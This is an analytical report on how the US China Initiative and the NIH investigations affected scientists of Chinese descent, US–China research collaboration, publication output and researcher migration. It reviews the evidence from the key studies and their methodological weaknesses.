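Higher failure rates could still have an innocent explanation, and Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, tried to rule one out. Their method, the outcome test, is based on how much evidence prosecutors require before bringing a case. If, for example, prosecutors go ahead only when they expect at least a 70% chance of winning, whoever the suspect is, their weakest cases against Chinese and non-Chinese defendants should fail about equally often. If the weakest cases against Chinese defendants fail more often, prosecutors probably accepted weaker evidence against them.

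Fang and Li collected 253 cases with 419 defendants, including 35 companies, up to June 2021. Defendants with Chinese names were more likely to have their cases dismissed or to be acquitted, and they were convicted on fewer counts, although their indictments were harsher on average. The pattern remained when Fang and Li looked only at borderline cases, and when they left out cases known only from press releases. They also examined share prices. When prosecutors announced that someone had stolen a listed company's secrets, its share price reacted much less if the defendant was of Chinese descent, suggesting that investors thought less had been lost.

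The economists conclude that prejudice "may have" tainted the department's decisions, and their caution seems right. Cases with a Chinese connection may be harder to prove because witnesses and documents are abroad, and prosecutors may have misjudged that difficulty without being prejudiced. The two studies also share most of their data, so neither independently confirms the other. Only 3% of the cases in Kim's study alleged theft from academic institutions. The results are fairly strong evidence of unequal treatment in trade-secret cases, but they provide little direct evidence about scientists charged over grant forms.

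### What scientists reported in 2021

Investigations can also affect scientists who are not investigated. In *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, a project of the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, Lee and Li surveyed scientists between May and July 2021, while the China Initiative was still running. From a list of 75,762 faculty members, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in science and engineering at 83 leading American universities, they invited all 14,247 with Chinese surnames and an equal number chosen at random from the rest. Of the 1,949 valid responses, 658 came from people who identified themselves as being of Chinese descent, 782 from people who did not, and the rest from people who did not state their background.

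| Response | Chinese descent | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Felt racially profiled by the US government | 42% | 9% |
| Felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance | 51% | 12% |
| Had limited communication with collaborators in China* | 41% | 13% |
| Had decided not to involve China in future projects* | 24% | 6% |

*Among those who had done research involving China in the previous three years.

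Among scientists of Chinese descent, 40% of US citizens reported considerable fear of surveillance, compared with 56% of non-citizens. Many foreign respondents also said the investigations had affected their plans to stay.

Employers seem to have added to the effect. Scientists who thought their university had discouraged work with China were more likely to have cut back communication with collaborators there (a correlation of 0.36). Feeling profiled by the government was less strongly correlated with cutting back (0.25). Several respondents wrote that they had dropped all Chinese collaboration because they could not tell what the rules allowed. One, an ecologist, did not know whether it was legal to write a paper together, even though the data were public. Others had moved to safer topics or stopped applying to certain federal agencies.

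The response rate was 6.8%, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Angry or frightened people may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the results. Fear could also have lowered them. Some scientists contacted Lee to ask whether the survey was genuine, colleagues told her they had suspected an FBI trap, and one respondent admitted changing answers about collaboration with China. No comparable survey exists from before 2018, so the results cannot show how much of the fear was new.

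The survey measures what people felt and what they said they did, so it cannot establish whether the government profiled anyone. But fear of an investigation can itself harm science, since a professor whose fear is mistaken may drop a project just as readily as one whose fear is justified. The gaps between the two groups are also large, and the replies would have to be very skewed to produce a difference of 51% to 12% if the groups did not actually differ.

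### The department's defence and the end of the initiative

The Justice Department maintained that it brought cases because of what people did, not because of their ethnicity. Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, gave the fullest defence in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), the speech that ended the programme on 23 February 2022. He said that genuine national security concerns had driven the department's actions, and mentioned four recent espionage prosecutions involving China and thefts ranging from semiconductor technology to seeds developed for pharmaceutical use.

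Olsen said that grouping cases under the name of one country had encouraged a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He did not concede that prosecutors had been biased, but he argued that the perception could itself damage security by alienating communities that Beijing also targets. He cited scientists' warnings that the grant prosecutions were chilling research, and he wanted a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

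Changes in how academic cases were handled probably mattered more than dropping the name. Olsen's division would now supervise these cases and consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission was material and whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. Prosecutors could leave a case to civil or administrative remedies, and a researcher who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would have a better chance of avoiding charges. A forgotten affiliation would mainly be a matter for the funding agency. However, several cases connected to China were still pending in December 2022, according to Mazzocco and Mei.

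NIH also continued its reviews. Between August 2022 and June 2026, it added 32 scientists and 22 job losses to its totals, a much slower pace than in the first two years.

Some members of Congress want the initiative back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but it did not become law. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee called for the initiative's return in its report on the Justice Department's 2026 budget.

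## What happened to collaboration and research output

In the 2021 survey, many scientists said they had cut back their work with China, and publication records also show a decline. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a think-tank paper critical of the restrictions, estimates that joint US–Chinese papers recently fell by about 20%. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific Isolation?* that American co-authors' share of Chinese researchers' papers fell from 3.5% in 2017 to 2.4% in 2021. Growth in Chinese science probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Chinese scientists were writing more papers, which could have reduced the American share even if no one dropped a partner, but the European share held steady at 2.4%.

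Fewer joint papers do not necessarily mean less research. A biologist who stops working with a collaborator in Shanghai may find one in Munich or publish alone. To measure the loss, economists have to estimate what the same scientists would have published if nothing had disrupted collaboration between the two countries.

### Comparing the change in two groups

The usual method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a similar unexposed group. For example, a study could compare how a hundred American laboratories with partners in China and a hundred with partners in Germany changed after the government started investigating ties with China in 2018.

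| Average papers per laboratory per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners in China | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Partners in Germany | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The laboratories with Chinese partners gained one paper a year, while those with German partners gained two. Without the investigations, the laboratories with Chinese partners would presumably also have gained two, and published 12 a year. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of one paper a year, or about 8%. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show this loss, because these laboratories still published more than before.

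The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so economists check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more credible, but some other event could still have affected only one group after 2018. The method also measures only the difference between the groups, so if the laboratories with German partners won grants that the others lost, the result would exaggerate the harm to science as a whole.

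### American life scientists with partners in China

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the NIH investigations. It followed senior life scientists at American institutions from 2015 to 2021, using PubMed, which indexes biomedical papers, and Dimensions, which covers all fields. The exposed group was 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had worked with other foreign colleagues in those years but with nobody in China up to 2018.

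Citations fell steeply in both groups because recent papers had had less time to be cited. Before the investigations, the exposed scientists received an average of 384 citations for each year's papers. For 2019 to 2021, the average fell 62% to 147. The comparison group's average fell 58%, from 114 to 48. If the exposed group's average had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 161, so the actual average was about 9% lower than expected.

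After adjusting for earlier output and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations to the exposed scientists' work fell by 10.5%. The number of PubMed papers these scientists published fell by only 2.1%. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work had become weaker or other researchers had become reluctant to cite it. Weaker work would be a loss to science, whereas reluctance to cite would mainly hurt the scientists' careers.

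Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* summarises an earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2020, in which PubMed citations fell by 7.1%. In the published version, the same fall is 10.1%. The damage may have been growing, but the authors also updated their older data between versions.

The weakest point is the assumption that two such different groups would have followed parallel trends. The exposed scientists started with more than three times as many citations. Other calculations give losses between 8% and 18%, and the highest figure comes from leaving out the adjustments for earlier output and ethnicity. The size of the effect depends heavily on how well those adjustments correct for the differences between the groups. The selection method adds to the problem because it always places a prolific scientist with partners in both China and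 Germany in the exposed group. Aghion and colleagues criticise another study for the same asymmetry.

Losses were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible, but they rose more steeply with a field's dependence on Chinese collaborators. Scientists at universities with publicised investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. This is consistent with the fear that scientists reported in the survey, which spread well beyond the people under investigation, but also with some other cause that affected everyone who worked with China.

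Twelve scientists interviewed for the study described how the damage came about. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one had all but closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to equipment in China, or to the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers they used to recruit through their partners there. Several said that to keep working with China they had to check constantly with university administrators, and that a reporting mistake could bring intense scrutiny. Many were reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions. Projects that never began reduce the number of papers only years later, so data ending in 2021 probably miss part of the loss.

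### Chinese researchers with American co-authors

The Chinese partners lost out too. Aghion and colleagues used Scopus, another large publication database, to study 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 and had none in Europe. The comparison group was 17,858 researchers in China who had relied on European co-authors and had none in the United States. Aghion and colleagues use "China Initiative" to mean all the American restrictions on joint research that began in 2018, including the NIH investigations.

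Relative to the comparison group, the exposed researchers published about 2% fewer papers a year after 2018. They published 9% fewer papers in the most-cited 5% of journals, and their citations fell by 6%. They found new co-authors as often as before, but more of these came from outside the United States, and their co-authors' publication records were weaker on average.

Researchers who had been cited most before the shock lost the most. The top third lost about 16 of their 118 citations a year, or 13%. Losses also depended on the American partner's role. In most laboratory sciences, the last author listed on a paper is the senior scientist who runs the project. Chinese researchers who had depended on American last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American partners had played supporting roles lost almost nothing, evidently because supporting partners were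 easier to replace.

People still quote an older figure of 13% for the average loss of citations. It comes from *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), a draft of the same study, and differs from the newer figure mostly because of arithmetic.

| Version | Citations lost per year | Divided by | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, as published | 5.3 | 39 (median) | about 13% |
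| July 2023, recalculated | 5.3 | 98.8 (mean) | 5% |
| October 2025 | 3.9 | 63.6 (mean) | 6% |

The 2023 draft divided the average loss by the median researcher's citations. The mean is the right figure to divide by, because a few very highly cited researchers pull it far above the median and their large losses also raise the average loss. Dividing by the mean gives a 2023 estimate of 5%, slightly lower than the current one. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024), the next draft, gives both kinds of figure, with 13% in the abstract and about 6% in the results. The lower percentage reflects the change of denominator rather than a finding of less damage.

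A more serious weakness of the 6% figure is that the two groups' citations were already moving differently before 2018. A statistical test suggests that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.006). The 23% figure for researchers who had depended on American last authors fails the same test. The average results for papers and for top-journal papers pass it, so the 9% fall in top-journal papers is the study's most reliable evidence of harm.

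### Students and scientists of Chinese descent

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) grouped people by ancestry instead of by co-authors. They used an algorithm to infer from names who was ethnically Chinese, so their exposed group includes American citizens. They also dated the start of the tensions to 2016, when China became a target in the American presidential campaign.

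The data on students came from the ORCID CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates in science and technology between 2008 and 2019. ORCID is a website where academics post their education and employment. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. For example, if 40 in 100 would otherwise have enrolled, about 34 did. Those who did enrol became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating.

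Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Some of those who stopped may still be doing research at companies. All these figures come from a May 2025 revision of the paper. Fortune (2024) reported on the first version, which put the enrolment figure at 16% and the fall in output at up to 6%.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the number of ethnically Chinese students would otherwise have kept pace with the number of other students. Chinese universities were improving quickly, and more students might have stayed at home regardless of US policy. However, that would not explain why many of the missing students went to other English-speaking countries. The CVs are also selective. ORCID holds more than 15 million, but only 1.8 million of those collected included a full educational history.

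Flynn and colleagues doubt that formal rules caused most of the decline and conclude that people were responding to perceived hostility. The decline began before the China Initiative, and it also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with no professional ties to China. Applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, although visa rules are the same across the country. Earlier research had found no rise in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants that could explain the drop.

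If they are right, repealing a screening rule would recover only part of the loss. But a government that singles out one nationality for checks may also add to the hostility, so the effects of the rules are hard to separate from those of the political climate.

The evidence on people without ties to China is mixed. In Jia and colleagues' data, Asian scientists who had no Chinese collaborators did about 9% better on citations after 2018 than non-Asian scientists who also had none. This suggests that, at least in medicine and biology, having Chinese collaborators mattered more than having an Asian surname. It doesn't refute Flynn and colleagues, because "Asian" is a much wider category than "ethnically Chinese" and the data cover only the life sciences.

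### Scientists who changed topics

Some researchers responded by changing research topics. Gang Chen, an MIT professor, moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics after being prosecuted in a case that was dropped in 2022. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for similar moves in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. Their exposed group was 6,926 grant-holding scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013. They matched these with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all in other countries.

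The study detected changes of topic by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those the scientist had cited before. A physicist who starts citing fluid mechanics journals, for example, has probably changed topics. From 2019, the exposed scientists changed topics more than the comparison group. They also received 17.5% less federal research money a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group.

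Changing topics seems to have protected some scientists' funding. Exposed scientists who switched topics received about as much federal money as comparison scientists who had also switched, while those who kept their old topics fell behind. But switching did not protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In fields with high drop-out rates, such as nanotechnology and particle physics, scientists who switched lost even more. Papers outside a researcher's usual area also tend to attract fewer citations.

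These results don't prove that changing topics saves grants, because scientists choose whether to move, and those with the best contacts may find it easiest both to enter a new field and to win funding. The 17.5% shortfall may reflect fewer applications as well as more refusals. Some scientists had reported applying less in the 2021 survey.

Matching can also distort a comparison, as Aghion and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose scientists exposed to the policy always publish one paper a year, while other scientists have a 50% chance of publishing one. To make the groups similar, an economist compares the exposed scientists only with others who happened to publish every year before the policy. Afterwards, this comparison group averages half a paper a year, so a policy with no effect appears to have raised the exposed group's output by half a paper a year. If the groups in the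 topic study match partly because of such luck, the true loss of funding could be larger than 17.5%.

### The pandemic, Chinese policy and earlier trends

All four studies include the years after 2018, when other changes could also have affected their results. The most obvious is the pandemic, which disrupted research everywhere, though China's restrictions could have been particularly harmful to American scientists with Chinese partners. Jia and colleagues found a significant decline as early as 2019, before the pandemic, and excluding papers about COVID-19 did not change their result. The pandemic is less of a concern for Aghion and colleagues' study, because both of their groups worked in China under the same restrictions.

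The decline in 2019 is early for an effect of NIH's open letter. NIH sent the letter in August 2018, when many of the papers published in 2019 must have been nearly finished. Aghion and colleagues cite a survey in which journals took an average of 17 weeks to review the papers they accepted. A scientist who abandoned a joint paper in late 2018 could therefore have published one fewer in 2019, but most of the effect of cancelled projects should have come later. Citations could have dropped sooner if colleagues were avoiding papers with Chinese connections.

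Chinese policy was also changing. Glennon, who co-wrote the enrolment study, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science* that the tensions were "very much mutual". China had long offered scientists abroad incentives to return. In March 2020 it also stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals, which gave them less reason to write papers with Americans. The 2020 change may account for some of the later losses among American scientists, but not for those in 2019. It explains the results on Chinese researchers less well, because it applied to both groups in that comparison.

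Trends that began before 2018 are a problem mainly for Aghion and colleagues' result on citations. They tried to rule out a long-standing difference by testing for a break in 2010, as if the policy had begun then, and found none. Jia and colleagues saw no sign that their groups' citations were diverging before the investigations. But if the tensions began to do damage in 2016, as Flynn and colleagues argue, the "before" years in the other studies include some of the harm, and those studies underestimate the total.

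Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* reports an experiment that avoids the problem of trends. American scientists and policymakers judged research proposals that were identical except for the partner country. Among policymakers, 68% unconditionally supported the proposal with Germany and 28% the one with China. Scientists seldom rejected either outright, but they rejected the one with China more often (4.5%, compared with 1.9% for Germany). The results show that a Chinese partner by itself makes a proposal less welcome, but they don't measure how much research was lost, because the projects were hypothetical.

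Political tension probably reduced the influence of scientists who had worked across the United States and China, typically by 5–10% of their citations. The studies can't separate the effect of any single rule, because the NIH investigations, the China Initiative, visa restrictions, the trade war and political rhetoric overlapped, and no study had a group that experienced only one of them.

### Losses to the United States and to China

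American losses were large partly because so many leading scientists had Chinese partners. In Jia and colleagues' study, the exposed scientists made up 31% of the sample but received about 60% of its citations. The study's lowest estimate of their loss, about 8%, comes from a method that gives highly cited scientists more weight. Multiplying 60% by 8% suggests that the sample as a whole lost about 5% of its citations, though this figure is rough because it counts a paper more than once if several of its authors are in the sample. The United States also lost some doctoral students who would otherwise have enrolled and might have worked there for decades.

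The directly measured loss to China was small. Aghion and colleagues calculate that their exposed researchers together lost about 92,000 citations a year, or 1.4% of all citations to Chinese papers in 2017. But they made up only about 5% of Chinese researchers, those who relied most on Americans and had no European partners. In total, about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American collaborators in 2018, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones, so China probably had more to lose.

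The authors also extended their estimate to the whole country. The American share of Chinese papers in top journals fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021. In their sample, the total loss of top-journal papers was about four times the direct loss of American contributions, so they multiplied the five-point fall by four to get a 20% loss. On this estimate, China would have published 72,000 such papers in 2021 instead of about 60,000. The calculation assumes that researchers with occasional American partners suffered in the same proportion as those who depended on them, and that American policy caused the whole fall in the American share. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the loss.

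Flynn and colleagues found no such damage in China, but they studied citations rather than co-authorship. Scientists based in China cited American research less after 2016, especially recent and advanced work, yet those who had relied on it most kept up their output. American scientists continued to cite Chinese work at the same rate on average. Losing an American co-author apparently harms Chinese scientists more than having fewer American papers to build on.

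Whether China's losses count as a cost depends on the policy's purpose. A government that wants to slow a rival's science may see fewer Chinese papers in leading journals as a success, but that was not the official aim of the China Initiative or the NIH investigations. American scientists could also have read and used the missing papers, since these studies count published work. Losing a paper on drug chemistry, for example, may weaken China slightly without protecting any American secrets.

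The fields with the largest losses offer some support for a strategic reading. Chinese output fell most in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering, some of which have military or commercial uses. Aghion and colleagues attribute the pattern to American dominance of those fields, which left Chinese researchers with few equally good partners elsewhere. They also report in their 2023 draft that, after 2018, Chinese researchers who had depended on American co-authors became more likely to write papers on topics that the US military funds heavily, including in new work with Chinese colleagues. This result would worry a security agency. They suggest that Beijing may have redirected these scientists towards subjects of military interest once their American partnerships weakened.

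Some of the damage fell on both the United States and China. Jia and colleagues compared the growth of each field in these two countries with its growth in 48 others. The fields in which American scientists with Chinese partners had lost the most citations grew more slowly in both countries, and the relationship was stronger for China. This is a correlation across fields, so other causes may have contributed. Aghion and colleagues write that the policy "produced no winners", but they also suggest that Europe may have gained, since Chinese researchers who lost American partners did not turn to purely Chinese teams.

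## Researchers who left and students who did not come

Some scientists responded to the tensions by leaving the United States, and some students never came. Scientists who move to China don't have to say why, and economists and sociologists usually learn of a move from the address on the scientist's next paper.

### Counting moves from addresses on papers

If someone's papers list an address in Ohio until 2018 and only a Wuhan address from 2020, the person has probably moved. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to a database of more than 200 million papers. The abstract of the preprint (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gave the number of papers as 2.3 million.

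They searched for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames, so their group includes American-born citizens as well as immigrants. They kept those whose first paper listed an American address, and dated each departure to the scientist's first paper after their last one with an American address.

This method misses anyone who stops publishing. A chemist who joins a battery company in Shenzhen and writes no more papers disappears from the data, just like one who does the same at a company in Ohio. The method also leaves out scientists who published in China as students before they came to the United States.

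People with two posts also complicate the count of departures. A professor who lists universities in both countries is counted as having left only when the American address disappears. After 2018, scrutiny of second jobs gave such people a reason to drop one, and Xie and colleagues cite a sharp fall in dual affiliations by 2021. A professor who already lived in Beijing and stopped listing a visiting post in California would be counted as a new departure.

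The dates are also approximate. A paper from 2019 may come from someone who moved before the China Initiative began in November 2018. The last year of data, 2021, is the least reliable, because a scientist who used only a Chinese address that year counts as having left even if they used an American address again in 2022.

### The rise in moves to China

Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published study, reports that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, so moves there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,760.

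The preprint has slightly lower figures for moves to China, but it breaks them down by year and field. The last column includes social scientists.

| Year | Engineering and computer science | Mathematics and physical science | Life science | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 77 | 149 | 131 | 370 |
| 2015 | 110 | 279 | 294 | 715 |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 1,062 |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 1,490 |

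Chemistry World quotes the study as describing a departure rate "75% higher" in the last three years, but the quoted passage gives no baseline. Accounts of the study often turn this into a more specific claim, that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. If the baseline is the average of the earlier years, much of the increase would have happened anyway, because departures had been climbing since at least 2000.

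In the preprint's counts, annual moves to China rose by about 85 each year from 2010 to 2018. Had that trend continued, there would have been about 3,580 moves from 2019 to 2021. There were 3,878, or 8% more, and about 70% of the excess came in 2021, the least reliable year. A straight line is a crude forecast, and the pandemic probably postponed some moves, so the real effect could be larger. Still, these counts are much better evidence of a long rise than of a sudden exodus in 2018.

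Moves to China by life scientists rose by 22% between 2018 and 2021, compared with just over 50% in each of the other two groups in the table. If NIH's investigations had driven the increase, life scientists should have led it, because NIH mainly funds medicine and biology. Among life scientists, however, moves by experienced researchers sped up after 2019 while moves by junior ones slowed. NIH was investigating established grant holders, so this split is some evidence that the investigations mattered.

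### What scientists said about leaving

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, nearly all of them professors.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 51% |
| Were unsure whether they felt safe | 21% |
| Were afraid of conducting research | 42% |
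| Felt unwelcome | 35% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had considered avoiding federal grants* | 45% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

*Among those who had held one.

The study's headline figure, that 72% do not feel safe, combines the second and third rows. About two-thirds of those who felt unsafe or unsure blamed government investigations, and nearly as many blamed anti-Asian violence, so screening was only part of what frightened them.

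Professors who stay in their jobs may still run smaller laboratories if they stop applying for federal grants. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid these grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% thought their Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion.

The sample probably exaggerates the fear. The Asian American Scholar Forum, founded in response to Gang Chen's prosecution, ran the survey and sent invitations through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. Nobody knows how many people received one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that scientists who felt affected were more likely to answer, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. A smaller University of Michigan survey in 2021, which had a 32% response rate, found that 32% of respondents had thought about moving to Asia and 26% about moving to Canada, Europe, Australia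 or New Zealand. In the Forum's larger survey, just under half had considered each of these moves.

Thinking about leaving is also far more common than leaving. Xie and colleagues write that the number who have gone to China is very small relative to all Chinese-American scientists and engineers. Surveys and publication data can also capture different losses. One survey respondent, a US citizen who had won a prestigious early-career grant, had quit an academic post because of what felt like an anti-Chinese atmosphere, and would have left the country if the pandemic had not stopped international travel. Publication data would show only that this scientist had stopped publishing.

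### Why most leading AI researchers stayed

Tracking individual researchers gives a more reassuring result. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, started with a sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, perhaps the leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten were at Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere.

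Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each person worked, so they could still track researchers who had stopped publishing. But their sample was only 100 people. If those people are typical of leading Chinese AI researchers in America, the true share returning to China over six years could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The study would also miss anyone who went to China and came back.

This result is compatible with the rising departures in the publication data, mainly because Xie and colleagues counted people and Sheehan and Zhuang measured a rate. If 2% of scientists of Chinese descent leave every year and their number in the United States grows from 50,000 to 100,000, yearly departures double from 1,000 to 2,000, although each scientist is as likely to stay as before. The group's growth does not explain the whole rise in departures, but the counts were published without the group's size,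 which is needed to calculate how much of the rise that growth explains.

AI researchers also have better alternatives inside the United States. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for American companies, more than half of them at large firms such as Google, Meta and Nvidia. They don't need federal grants, so they don't have to fear the forms. Silicon Valley pay is often two or three times that at big Chinese technology firms, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). A frightened computer scientist can therefore leave a university without leaving the country, but a particle physicist has fewer such options, and the best-equipped laboratory offering a job may be in Hefei.

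Seniority matters too, though the evidence is thinner. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, assistant professors were more likely than full professors to consider moving abroad, while full professors were more likely to consider avoiding grants. Moving is harder for an established professor, who has a house, a laboratory and perhaps children at school. Six of the 87 AI researchers who stayed were still doctoral students or postdocs in 2025 and may leave later.

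For *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, Wang (2024) compiled profiles of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 leading American universities in the summer of 2024. About half had been appointed within the previous seven years, and Wang infers that the tensions have driven out mid- and late-career professors.

The data don't support that inference. The study is a single snapshot and doesn't track departures. Wang reports that the number of these professors, based on their appointment dates, grew by about 10% a year from 2000. A group that grew at that rate and lost no members would have 49% of its members in their first seven years, which is almost exactly what he found. Departures could have produced the same pattern, but so could a hiring boom, and Wang warns against causal readings. The snapshot does show that American departments appointed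 roughly 500 professors of Chinese descent during and after the China Initiative, and that nearly half of the newest appointments were in AI.

### Fewer arrivals

Flynn and colleagues estimate that Chinese students became about 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who came have become somewhat less likely to stay. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. About 83% of more recent graduates were still there as of 2023, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

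*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traced researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. The share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2% (The Information, *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*). Among those with a first degree from China, 69% worked there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作*, 2026).

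These percentages describe different people in each year, so the American share would fall even if nobody left, provided that Chinese universities and companies added authors faster. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up suggests this is mostly what happened, since few of the people already in America in 2019 had left. Ma also said that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen since 2022, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). He presumably meant their share of the American workforce, because a growing proportion of Chinese graduates work in China.

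Outside AI, the counts of people moving to China have kept rising. The second Stanford SCCEI summary describes a 2026 study by Ru, Tang and colleagues, who tracked authors in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They counted 31 scientists moving to China from abroad in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. In total, they counted nearly 10,000, more than half of them from the United States. Like the counts by Xie and colleagues, these don't show what share of scientists moved, and the journals were publishing far more work from China by the end of the period.

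Figures for 2024 and later come mostly from lists of names. *Coming Home*, a think-tank blog post by Kim, reports that at least 85 scientists and engineers working in the United States took full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Times Higher Education counted more than a dozen very prominent scientists who had made the move by early September 2026. These lists show that leading scientists are still leaving, but they are poor evidence of a trend because they depend heavily on what universities announce and journalists notice.

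### Push and pull

A scientist may leave because the United States has become less attractive or because China has become more so. Nationality-based screening, through investigations and visa checks, is only part of what makes the United States less attractive. Cuts to research budgets also affect American-born biologists, and street harassment is unrelated to research rules. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year, and they were more likely than the others to consider leaving.

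China offered researchers strong incentives to move there before 2018. Between 2011 and 2017, its Young Thousand Talents programme offered more than 3,500 researchers, typically under 40, money and benefits to relocate full-time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). More recently, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers (The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026)).

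The work itself now attracts AI researchers to China. Ma described the shift as both push and pull, and called China's AI industry "formidable", in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Sheehan said in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years earlier, a researcher who wanted to do the best work had to come to America, but by 2025 China offered many such opportunities. The same article mentions Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent.

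Scientists' destinations offer a rough way to separate China's pull from the United States' push. If the only change had been that China became more attractive, moves to China would have risen but moves to Canada or Germany would not. If the United States had become less attractive, both should have risen. Between 2010 and 2021, yearly moves to China rose by about 1,330, while moves to all other countries rose by about 390, from roughly 470 to 860. China accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase, which suggests that its pull was the larger force over the whole period.

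The test has limits. Growth in the number of Chinese-American scientists would raise both figures. A scientist frightened by investigations may also choose China for its language and family ties, and would then look like a case of pull. Family is also a large factor in its own right. Kim cites a 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students in American science and engineering programmes, in which 41% of those planning to return gave reuniting with family as their main reason. Many are only children with ageing parents, and repealing a screening rule would not remove that reason to return.

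Since 2025, conditions in the United States may have become a bigger factor in researchers' decisions to leave, relative to opportunities abroad. Yisu Zhou, a sociologist at Duke Kunshan University, told Times Higher Education that the second Trump administration's science policy had accelerated the departures. He said China's long-term commitment provides stable funding that America now lacks. Nobody has yet published counts that could test this. If he is right, much of the recent damage comes from budgets rather than nationality checks.

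### What a departure costs

When a scientist leaves, the United States still gets some benefit from the scientist's later work, because American companies can read the papers. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this remaining benefit by linking people of all nationalities who earned American science doctorates between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers, and then to patents that cited those papers. About 10% of those still publishing had left within five years and 25% within fifteen, and these rates have been stable for decades.

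A patent that cites a paper is a sign that someone has used the research. The table shows who owned the patents that cited emigrants' work, per 100 citations.

| Owner of the citing patent | Work published before leaving | Work published after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | 50 |
| Destination country | 2 | 10 |
| All other countries | 28 | 40 |

On this measure, when a scientist leaves, the United States makes about 29% fewer citations to their later work than if they had stayed (50 instead of 70). The rival country they move to makes only eight more, and companies in third countries make most of the other 12.

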